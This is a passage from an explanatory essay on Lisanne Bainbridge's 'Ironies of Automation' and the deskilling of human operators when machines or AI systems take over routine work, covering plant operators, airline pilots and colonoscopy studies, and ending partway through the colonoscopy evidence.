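# The Ironies of Automation as an Argument Against Handing Skills to Machines

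## What is the worry about losing a skill to a reliable machine?

The ironies of automation, named by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), are problems that arise when a machine takes over the routine part of a job and leaves a person to deal with the rest. One is that people who stop doing the routine work get out of practice, yet they must step in when the machine fails and the work is likely to be harder than usual. People now have the same worry about AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI systems.

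Not every lost skill is a cause for worry. An adult who learned long division at school but has used a calculator ever since may be unable to divide 7,254 by 31 on paper, and hardly anyone would call this a misfortune. It is more worrying when an operator at a chemical plant loses the skill of controlling the process by hand. The operator used to bring the output to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, but for years an automatic controller has done this while the operator watches. When the controller fails, the operator takes over and overcorrects, first one way and then the other. The output swings above and below its target, and the operator still has to find the original fault.

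The adult with the calculator and the person at the plant both lost a skill because a machine did the task well. If the loss is harmless for the adult with the calculator but dangerous at the plant, something besides the loss itself must explain the difference.

### The calculator objection

Many people treat the calculator as the right model for newer machines. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) collects several such comparisons, including one by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said that people adapted to calculators and that AI is a more extreme version of the same change. The Sheffield academic Carlo Ludovico Cordasco turned the comparison into an argument in *No, AI won't deskill students* (2026), prompted by the University of Chicago's decision to give all its students and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

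Cordasco sets aside the pleasure of being good at something and considers only skills that are still useful to us. Cordasco argues that if a tool is bad at a task, people still need the skill, and poor results will push them to keep it. For example, a student who relies on an unreliable AI hands in work full of errors and gets a low mark. If the tool is reliably good, people no longer need the skill, just as nobody needs to work out square roots by hand. Cordasco does see a problem when a student still needs a skill but finds this out too late to learn it, and blames that on examiners who let fluent, empty work pass.

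The tool also has to be at hand whenever the task comes up. Voinea and colleagues recount that in 1975 some teachers feared children would be unable to count if their calculator batteries died. A child who has a phone today has a spare calculator. People can also put the effort they save on one task into another. Cordasco credits the calculator with freeing people for harder mathematics, and decades of classroom studies found no general erosion of mathematical skill. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (2025), finds a similar pattern in older tools. Sailors gave up reading the stars in detail for the sextant, and later the sextant for satellite navigation, so individuals could do less unaided while the work as a whole got better.

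The strongest form of the objection is that if a tool does a task reliably and is always available, the skill it replaces no longer has a use. Losing the skill would then do no harm, and people would benefit from no longer having to maintain it.

When the machine fails, the person has to deal with the failure and may need the old skill, but they are out of practice because the machine has been so reliable.

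A plant controller doesn't fit either half of Cordasco's dilemma, because it is good at its task on almost every day of the year and useless on one or two. On the good days, nothing pushes the operator to keep the skill up. A student's errors show in the mark, but a rusty operator's plant runs as well as anyone else's because the controller is running it. Appiah calls this the paradox of partial automation: the better the system performs, the less prepared people are for the rare moments when it doesn't. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) makes a related point in reply to Cordasco in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*. He takes the story in Plato's *Phaedrus* of an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing because it will make people forgetful, and applies it to rulers who govern through written reports. While things go well, hardly anyone notices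 how little these rulers know about the facts behind the reports, and by the time things go badly, it is often too late for minor fixes.

Cordasco accepts part of this. Some emergencies require a skill sooner than anyone could learn it, so we train some pilots to fly when the automation fails and some surgeons to operate when the equipment does. Cordasco treats these as a few deliberate exceptions and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to preserve a skill. Appiah adds that not everybody needs to keep the skill. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching basic celestial navigation out of concern that an enemy might jam satellite signals, and a few proficient sailors may be enough for a fleet. But a small reserve of skilled people helps less at a plant with one operator on shift at night, because the plant doesn't have the time a fleet probably has to find its expert. The remaining disagreement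 is about how many jobs are like the pilot's, where the skill must be ready before the emergency.

Calculators may also be an unusually easy case because they take over so little. Voinea and colleagues divide work with a tool into an input, a transformation and an output, and a calculator does only the transformation. Friends who split a restaurant bill still have to decide which numbers to add, why they should divide and what the answer means. A language model can do all of this for them, including framing the question. The calculator may therefore be a poor precedent for tools that can also handle the input and output, even if it is a fair one for tools that only do sums.

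### What people hand over and what they keep

Skill offloading means letting a tool do a skilled task that a person used to do, so that the person stops practising it. A driver who follows spoken directions everywhere and no longer plans a route has offloaded route-planning. A pupil who works out a sum and then checks it on a calculator has not offloaded arithmetic, because the pupil still practises it. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use the broader term "cognitive offloading" for any reliance on outside support that reduces mental labour. They also distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying, which people learn through practice for particular tasks, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Their tentative view is that offloading threatens skills much more than the basic abilities underlying them.

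After a task is automated, a person must still watch the machine, judge its output and take over when it fails. This remaining work is the residual task. For an airline pilot, it includes watching the autopilot and flying by hand if it disconnects. The residual task can be large even where designers have automated the initial response to an emergency. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the example of nuclear power plants, where electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme abnormality, but operators must still take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

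A fallback skill is the skill a person needs for the residual task after the machine fails. For the pilot, it includes handling the aircraft and working out what has gone wrong. The fallback skill can differ from the offloaded skill, and much depends on how far they overlap. A shopkeeper whose calculator breaks can use a phone instead of doing long division, but the plant operator needs almost the same skill that the controller took over.

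Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a person once had. Scientific American describes accountants who lost an automated system after working with it for more than a decade and had by then forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, similarly defines deskilling as the atrophy of an existing skill through disuse, and adds that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though their accumulation erodes the skill. A trainee who never learned to do the accounts by hand has a different problem, having had no skill to lose. Bainbridge instead applied the word to jobs that automation had reduced to monitoring. Cordasco reserves it for the loss of skills that people still need, and so denies that calculators deskilled anyone. A definition that doesn't mention harm is better, because it leaves open whether a particular case of deskilling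 was harmful.

Offloading a skill to a tool is safe if losing the skill adds no more than a trivial amount to the expected harm from the tool's failures. The shopkeeper's case is safe, since a dead calculator causes a minute's delay whether or not the shopkeeper remembers long division. The comparison is between two people who both have the tool, only one of whom still practises the skill. It doesn't compare having the tool with doing without it, so a machine can be well worth having even when offloading the skill to it is unsafe.

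### Three questions

Arguments about deskilling often conflate three questions: whether the skill declines, whether the decline does harm, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit of the machine. Each needs different evidence. Researchers have to test people without the tool to find out whether a skill declines, and look at what happens when the tool fails or is missing to find out whether the decline does harm. To weigh that harm against the benefit, they have to look at results over the whole period, including when the tool works.

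A dispute about colonoscopy shows how easily an answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. After physicians in Poland began using an AI system that flags adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without the system. This is evidence of decline, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons for doubt, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Appiah counters with a pooled analysis of 24,000 patients in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%, and concludes that the combination of doctor and machine is plainly beneficial even if the doctors became a little less sharp.

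Perhaps it is, although Margondai and colleagues also cite a randomised trial that found no benefit from the same class of assistance. But the pooled figure describes doctors whose AI system is working. It doesn't measure how much worse they do when the system is down, or how often that happens. Even if the drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is real, it doesn't settle whether hospitals should give up the AI.

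The same point applies to the plant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten disturbances a year end in damage under manual control, and that the controller cuts this to one. If the operator's loss of skill doubles the damage from that one, the plant still suffers only a fifth of the damage it used to, and the owners would be foolish to remove the controller. If the operator had stayed in practice, though, the damage would have been only a tenth. The offloading is therefore both unsafe and worth having, and the sensible next question is how much it would cost to keep the operator in practice.

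A decline in skill does not necessarily cause harm. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) warn in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that it is far from inevitable that people will perform worse when a more automated system fails and they must intervene. The conventional view treats this as the trade-off for better performance in routine conditions. Wickens and colleagues reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation did not necessarily make people respond worse to failures. Hancock and colleagues suggest that good displays and training to expect the unexpected may partly explain this finding.

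### Why the evidence begins with plants and cockpits

Most of the older evidence comes from human-factors research, also called ergonomics, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics* defines as the scientific study of how people interact with the other elements of a system. Cuevas, Velázquez and Dattel, in *Editors' Introduction*, trace it to the Second World War, when engineers were putting advanced instruments into complex aircraft. According to a history from the Society, British psychologists had begun work on aviation and armoured equipment in 1939. One of them, Norman Mackworth, studied how well people keep watch, and others studied how they steer things by hand. Cockpits and process plants (oil refineries, chemical works, power stations) then became the early cases for automation because computers could take over much of their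 moment-to-moment control while a human stayed responsible for the whole. Failures there have serious consequences, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop while the pilot thinks. Simulators also let researchers make a machine fail on purpose and watch what people did. But theory lagged behind the equipment. In February 1983, the year Bainbridge's paper appeared, nine specialists met in Florida to discuss people who supervise automated machines, and they conceded in their report that designers were still "neophytes" at building such systems.

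## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

In September 1982, five months before the Florida meeting, Bainbridge presented her paper at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden. She worked in the psychology department of University College London. It was not an invited talk. *Automatica*, a journal of control engineering, published a revised version in 1983. It is five pages long, including references, and deals mostly with process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

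Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Engineers automate a plant partly to depend less on its operators, but she thought that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, credit her with a stronger definition, in which an irony is a solution that makes the problem worse. She did warn that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. But her own definition also fits a plant that runs far better after automation and still depends on its operators in ways the designers did not expect.

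### The tasks nobody could automate

Designers may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. The first is that designers' own mistakes can cause much of the trouble once a plant is running. She gave no figures for this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret. The second is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not think how to automate.

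Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who can end up with an "arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them. For example, a plant may run and shut down automatically while operators still start it up and handle abnormal conditions by hand.

If the automatic system goes wrong, the operator must either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault.

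### Manual control

The example of the plant operator who overcorrects after years of watching comes from Bainbridge. She took the contrast between smooth and oscillating control from studies in which experienced and inexperienced operators made a step change, moving the output from one steady level to another.

She then said that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, particularly the refinements of gain and timing. Gain is how strongly the operator responds to an error of a given size. If an operator opens a valve too far, or opens it again before the first adjustment has taken effect, the output overshoots, and the correction can overshoot too. So an operator who was once experienced may no longer be.

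Being out of practice also makes it harder to find the fault. A practised operator can work "open-loop", making the whole adjustment from knowledge of how the process will respond. A rusty operator has to make a change and wait to see what happens. If the temperature then keeps rising, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is the fault in the plant or the operator's last change. Correcting bad changes also adds to the workload. Something is probably already wrong with the process, so it may need unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who takes over needs more skill and a lighter load than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier load.

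### Knowledge of the plant

An unusual fault may call for a strategy that nobody has written down. According to Bainbridge, operators who have worked out for themselves how to control a plant know a lot about how it behaves, such as which temperatures rise when a flow drops. They use this knowledge, which she called long-term knowledge, to think of new strategies. She saw two problems here for people who only monitor the machine.

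Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She asked her readers to consider any subject in which they had passed a school examination and which they had not thought about since. She also argued that operators' knowledge develops only through use, with feedback about whether it worked. Trainees who are taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand much of it, because they have no framework that gives it meaning, and they won't remember much of it, because they have not connected it with the rest of the task.

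Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of the people monitoring them, who had once run the same processes by hand. Later generations of operators would lack that experience and could not be expected to have the same skills. If she was right, an automated plant's early safety record can be misleading, because it may depend heavily on skills people acquired before the automation arrived. Problems might appear only as those people retire.

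### The running picture

An operator who understands the plant in general still has to know what it is doing now. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage". It consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, for instance that one furnace will soon need less power and that another can wait. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators at manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

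This problem differs from loss of skill, because an operator who practised on a simulator yesterday may still not know what the plant is doing tonight. It is part of what researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people take over a process more slowly or less well if they were watching it instead of controlling it. Bainbridge has since connected it with practice as well, because working out what the plant is doing is itself a skill, and operators of automated systems may have had little chance to learn it.

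### Monitoring, and the job that remains

Bainbridge pointed out that these difficulties may remain even if the operator only has to watch the system and call a supervisor when something goes wrong, because the supervisor may be out of practice too. She also cited vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

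The automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by counteracting the changes the fault produces, so the readings may look normal until the problem is beyond control.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators turned off the automatic control at night and ran the process by hand unless managers were there to stop them. She used this example to introduce her point that skill matters to the people who have it. Skilled operators know that they can take over if they have to. Without that confidence, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and it offers no opportunity to acquire or maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires. Skill also gives workers status, and she thought operators whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring would insist on high pay as the last symbol of the status they had lost.

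For evidence about operators' attitudes, Bainbridge cited a preliminary correlational study by Ekkers and colleagues from 1979. Operators reported a greater feeling of achievement where the process was easy to control, the interface was good and the work was varied. They reported less stress where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or through adequate automatic equipment. The study therefore supports her point about varied work, but it doesn't show that automation itself makes operators unhappy.

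Bainbridge argued that a very successful automated system may require the greatest investment in operator training, which she called "perhaps the final irony." Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in thinking about the process as part of their normal work, but they get less of it when the system rarely needs them.

### The lost-practice argument

Bainbridge did not number her premises or present the paper as one argument. But much of it fits together as what can be called the lost-practice argument:

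- **P1.** The machine sometimes fails, and a person must deal with the failure.
- **P2.** Dealing with the failure needs skills that the routine work exercised.
- **P3.** Those skills fade, or never form, without practice.
- **P4.** Watching the machine is no substitute for practice.
- **P5.** Nothing else fills the gap at acceptable cost.

If all five are true, someone who has handed the routine work to a machine will handle its failures worse than someone who has kept practising. This increases the harm to expect when the machine fails, but the total harm also depends on how often it fails, which P1 gives only as "sometimes". To show that the offloading is unsafe, one must also show that failures are common enough, or bad enough, for the lost skill to make more than a trivial difference overall.

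For P1, Bainbridge relied on the division of work in existing plants and on a prediction that automated systems would always involve people substantially. She predicted this because automating some kinds of operation costs more than the product justifies, and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Wiener and Curry (1980), in the NASA report *Flight-Deck Automation*, similarly assumed that airliners would keep their crews because removing them would be socially and politically unacceptable. These reasons depend on prices and public opinion, which can change. Bainbridge also recognised that P1 is false of any process that can safely shut itself down and wait for repair.

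P2 is based on her statement that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is controlling the process from moment to moment. She supports this with an analysis of the task, in which steadying a process takes manual control and devising a new strategy takes knowledge of how the process behaves. But she also said that failures call for unusual actions, which raises a difficulty. If an emergency had nothing in common with routine work, years of routine work would not prepare an operator for it, and the operator would lose little by giving up that work. She would presumably answer that routine control builds the general knowledge people use to devise unusual actions. That is plausible for a chemical plant, but it needs separate support for other kinds of work.

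P3 combines a claim about people who once had the skill with one about people who never acquired it. Bainbridge asserted without a citation that physical skills deteriorate when they are not used. The studies of step changes that she mentioned just before this compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, not experienced operators before and after years of watching a machine. She inferred that an expert who was out of practice would perform like a novice. To support her claim about memory, she relied on readers' experience of forgetting school subjects. On newcomers, she cited a 1981 paper by Duncan for the narrower point that training people to recognise faults is not enough to teach them to deal with unknown ones. She described the worry about later generations only as "some concern".

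Wiener and Curry had collected testimony from aviation. Flight instructors had noticed a loss of skill in pilots who used automatic equipment extensively. Copilots on highly automated wide-body jets often became captains on less automated narrow-body jets, where they had to fly more by hand. The people who reported the problem felt they had solved it by asking these copilots to turn off the automation for a while before retraining. Many crew members already turned off the autopilot regularly, on their own initiative, to keep up their skills. One training manager had doubled part of the training for such copilots, some of whom had spent only eight or nine months on the automated aircraft, but the manager complained more about inactivity and complacency than about poor handling.

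This testimony is useful because it comes from people who watched pilots return to manual flying. But it contains no measurements, and it suggests that pilots could regain the skill they had lost. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident or incident that anyone had attributed even partly to lost flying proficiency. They thought automation would probably reduce manual skill, and listed the speed of the decline and the effect of periodic practice as unanswered questions. So when Bainbridge wrote, professionals reasonably believed P3 but had little direct evidence for it.

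P4 follows from Bainbridge's claim that people learn about a process by acting on it and finding out whether they were right, though the wording is not hers. An operator who only watches makes no control decisions, so gets no feedback on them. She also cited a review of memory research for the finding that people remember information better the more they have processed it for meaning. She wondered whether a display that is too easy to read would teach operators less about the plant, but made clear this was speculation.

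P5 is the premise furthest from the paper. Bainbridge spent much of the paper on possible remedies, including regular manual control and simulator practice, so she cannot have thought that nothing would fill the gap, but she did think the substitutes were limited and could be expensive. Nobody can program a simulator with an unknown fault, and written procedures cannot cover every possibility. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. "At acceptable cost" is not in her text, although her final irony about training comes close to it.

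Without P5 the argument shows only that people need some other way of staying in practice. Bainbridge herself did not recommend returning to manual control. She concluded that automation doesn't necessarily remove the difficulties, and that resolving them may take even more technological ingenuity than ordinary automation does.

The experiments Bainbridge cited on people working with automatic equipment gave mixed results. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse that same year, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when environmental conditions were abnormal. They reported more planning in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think about the problem. Automation can therefore help people in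 an emergency as long as it is still working. These experiments did not test what happens to skills over the years.

### The checking argument

Bainbridge wrote that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the controller is working properly. She considered this irony more serious than the problem of keeping people attentive.

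This is difficult partly because the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, for example, the temperature may have to follow a particular curve over several hours, so a reading that is right at noon can be wrong at two o'clock. Special training or a special display can solve this.

Bainbridge argued that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, taking more factors into account and using more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions. In that case, an operator who disagrees with the computer has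 no good reason to trust their own judgement.

The checking argument would hold even if P3 were false and skills never faded. An operator who practises every day and is as good as any operator has ever been still cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer is faster and takes more into account. So no amount of practice is a complete remedy on its own. The lost-practice argument can likewise hold where the checking argument doesn't. A company may automate a task to save money even though its staff do it just as well as the machine. The staff can then check the machine's work for as long as they keep their skills, but will become worse at taking over once they lose them.

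The two arguments also concern different parts of the work left to the operator. Lack of practice makes it harder to take over after a failure, while the checking argument is about recognising that the machine has made a bad decision. An alarm that reliably signalled every failure would solve the checking problem, but the operator would still be out of practice.

Bainbridge supported the checking argument almost entirely with reasoning. The closest thing to data was a study, reported by Ephrath in 1980, in which a system performed worse when a computer helped its operators. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their work. The study shows that the work of checking can outweigh the benefit of the computer's help, but not that checking is impossible.

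The argument also has limits that Bainbridge's strong wording can obscure. A person can sometimes check a result without being able to produce it. A school administrator who couldn't construct the best timetable for a thousand pupils can still see that a timetable puts one teacher in two rooms at once. An operator who can't follow a controller's calculations can see that a tank is about to overflow. Monitoring is impossible only if the operator has no such independent test, or no time to apply it. Bainbridge's claim was about checking in real time, and she suggested that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's work, the computer should use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

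### Where the paper came from and how people received it

Bainbridge wrote partly against the background of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where investigators found that operator errors had contributed. Strauch (2017) writes in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that this led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Strauch, a retired investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts Bainbridge among those who explained why that would make matters worse.

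Wiener and Curry had raised many of the same issues three years before Bainbridge, including fading skills, poor monitoring and the effects of automation on job satisfaction. They drew on accidents, including one in which a Boeing 707's autopilot disengaged so "gracefully" that the crew did not react until the aircraft was in a steep spiral. It lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. Bainbridge cited their paper, in part for the point that automatic systems should fail obviously. Her paper has been more influential. Strauch reports that by November 2016 Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited it, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's. He suggests that it reached a wider audience because it was brief, covered more than aviation and appeared when engineers had become more receptive.

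Strauch also places Bainbridge in the tradition of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who divided human performance into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Bainbridge has rejected this account. She trained at Oxford in the early 1960s in Ted Crossman's group, which studied process operators at work, and later became known for criticising Rasmussen's models. In her view, they left out how people build a picture of a changing situation, which is the subject of her passage on working storage. Little in the 1983 text supports Strauch's account. Strauch quotes Bainbridge's call for a "reliable automatic response" as though it referred to the operator's practised reactions, but Bainbridge was writing about equipment that must respond to failures too fast for any person to handle.

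By the paper's thirtieth anniversary, researchers had applied its ironies to financial trading and cloud computing, and had concluded that faster and more reliable technology had not removed them. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds five new ironies for AI, including how hard AI systems are to understand and how opaque their limitations are. Hollnagel and Dekker raise an issue that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the "substitution principle", which is the assumption that a machine can replace one part of a system without unintended effects on the rest. They argue that this generally holds only if the parts do not interact. The lost-practice argument describes one such interaction, in which a machine that takes over an operator's work also changes what the operator can do.

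Strauch concluded that the ironies had not been resolved and would not be soon, but also reported that flying had become much safer. Around 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. As of 2017, its most recent fatal one had been in 2013. Better equipment, procedures, oversight and training probably all contributed. Both findings can be true because people can remain bad at handling failures while the failures become rarer.

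Strauch compared Bainbridge's claims with a series of accidents to show how well she had predicted later events. The closest match involved a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had entered unsuitable settings in the automatic navigation system and then left the bridge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the second mate took over the steering and made the swings larger. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. This looks much like the plant operator whose corrections make the output oscillate. But the second mate didn't know what settings the captains had chosen, and investigators criticised the crew's training on the navigation system. Strauch gives no evidence that the second mate had once steered better and had lost the skill through disuse.

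In another of Strauch's cases, an observer could easily mistake a longstanding weakness for deskilling. In 1994 a turboprop airliner crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio, after its captain failed to notice that it was flying too slowly. The captain usually let the autopilot fly such approaches. But the captain had failed a flight examination, partly because of difficulties with instrument approaches, before ever flying an aircraft with that kind of automation.

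## Do experienced people lose skills when a machine does the routine work?

Bainbridge gave little direct evidence that skilled operators get worse once they stop doing the work. To test this part of P3, a researcher would ideally measure experienced people before they start using a machine and again some years later, and do the same with colleagues who kept working without it. Each available study follows only part of this design.

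### Forgetting without any practice

The simplest case is people who stop using a skill altogether. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) report in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that the pilots' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) had lasted surprisingly well as long as the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These cognitive skills include recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remain, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal.

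American flying rules make a similar distinction. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility without passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which relies more on cognitive skills.

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since estimated how fast skills fade, including an influential one by Arthur and colleagues in 1998. Tatel (2023) writes in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that earlier researchers generally found greater loss after longer gaps, but mostly studied gaps of days or weeks. Studies of such short gaps provide little evidence of how much skill an operator loses after years without controlling a plant by hand.

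Tatel's dissertation led to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports, some with gaps of months or years. It covers skills that involve movement, from surgical procedures to handling military equipment. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores vary), or nearly one standard deviation over a year. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. This partly answers Wiener and Curry's question of how quickly manual skill declines.

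These figures look worse than the 1971 results for hand-eye skills, probably because the people studied had learned their skills less well. The meta-analysis compares people at the end of their training with the same people later, so it mainly describes recent learners. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had qualified in those skills. A pilot with 20 years of daily practice has learned the skill far more deeply, and there is no good reason to expect that pilot to lose half of it in six months.

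Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, combined 111 results from studies of training relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss was 0.08 after less than a day without practice, and between 0.24 and 0.84 after longer periods. People lost more when the task made greater cognitive demands, and when it consisted of separate steps with a definite end instead of continuous adjustment. This fits the 1971 experiment. A pilot who hasn't flown for a while is more likely to leave out a step in a procedure than to forget how to hold the aircraft level.

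### Airline pilots after years of automation

Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation occasionally for practice, and pilots are supposed to keep track of what it does, for example by checking a new course against a chart. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether this is enough to maintain pilots' skills.

The researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which holds the route and guides the aircraft from one point to the next. All 16 said they had practised flying and navigating without such aids during their early training. Only two still practised hand flying with all the aids switched off, and none practised navigating without the computer.

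Casner and colleagues first had the pilots fly by hand along a route stored in the computer. In the hardest condition, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. They still did well on the arrival, straying off course once in 48 course assignments. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 when the automation was flying, and the difference could easily be chance. They had more trouble with the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were somewhat rusty but mostly intact.

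The pilots then had to navigate with radio beacons and a chart instead of the flight management computer. All but one could still tune the equipment correctly, and all but one could easily fly to a beacon. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven of the 16 misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Four passed at least two nautical miles to one side of it, and the other three announced it at least three nautical miles too early or too late. Three pilots went below the minimum altitude on the chart. Only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors.

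In the last part of the experiment, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. Each time, almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was or prevent the consequences. When an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 of the 16 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, one of them 13 times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular retraining did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

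About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56. Casner and colleagues think that some pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so had lost the skill of navigating without it. If so, pilots who watch the computer attentively may keep some of their skill, which would count against P4. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Easily distracted people may also navigate worse whether or not they have ever used a computer.

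The experiment's main weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. The pilots may always have made some of these errors. Any crew would find it hard to fly without a reliable airspeed reading, for example. Without earlier scores, the results also cannot show that navigation had declined more than hand flying, because misjudging a point by three miles and missing a speed by 10 knots are not errors on a common scale. The 1971 experiment partly makes up for this, because it tested the same pilots before and after a gap and found the same pattern.

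Other evidence suggests that hand-flying skills decline more than Casner and colleagues' results imply. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of precision than total flying experience or time since flight school.

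Both results can be right. Casner and colleagues counted an error in speed or altitude only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off target, whereas the larger study measured how far pilots deviated on average. A pilot can therefore become less precise and still stay within the limits. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted when she wrote that people lose the refinements of gain and timing, but it doesn't support her further inference that an expert who is out of practice will perform like a novice. The larger study can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often, since long-haul pilots experience both.

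### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for growths on a screen. The AI takes over only part of the search, by marking suspicious spots. The doctor still steers the camera, looks at the images and removes any growths that need removing. The search is mostly visual and doesn't fit neatly into either of the two groups of skills that pilots use.

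In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that adenoma detection in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using an AI system. Four Polish centres introduced the system at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers looked back at 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The six-point fall was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Detection fell at all four centres, and the result held after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

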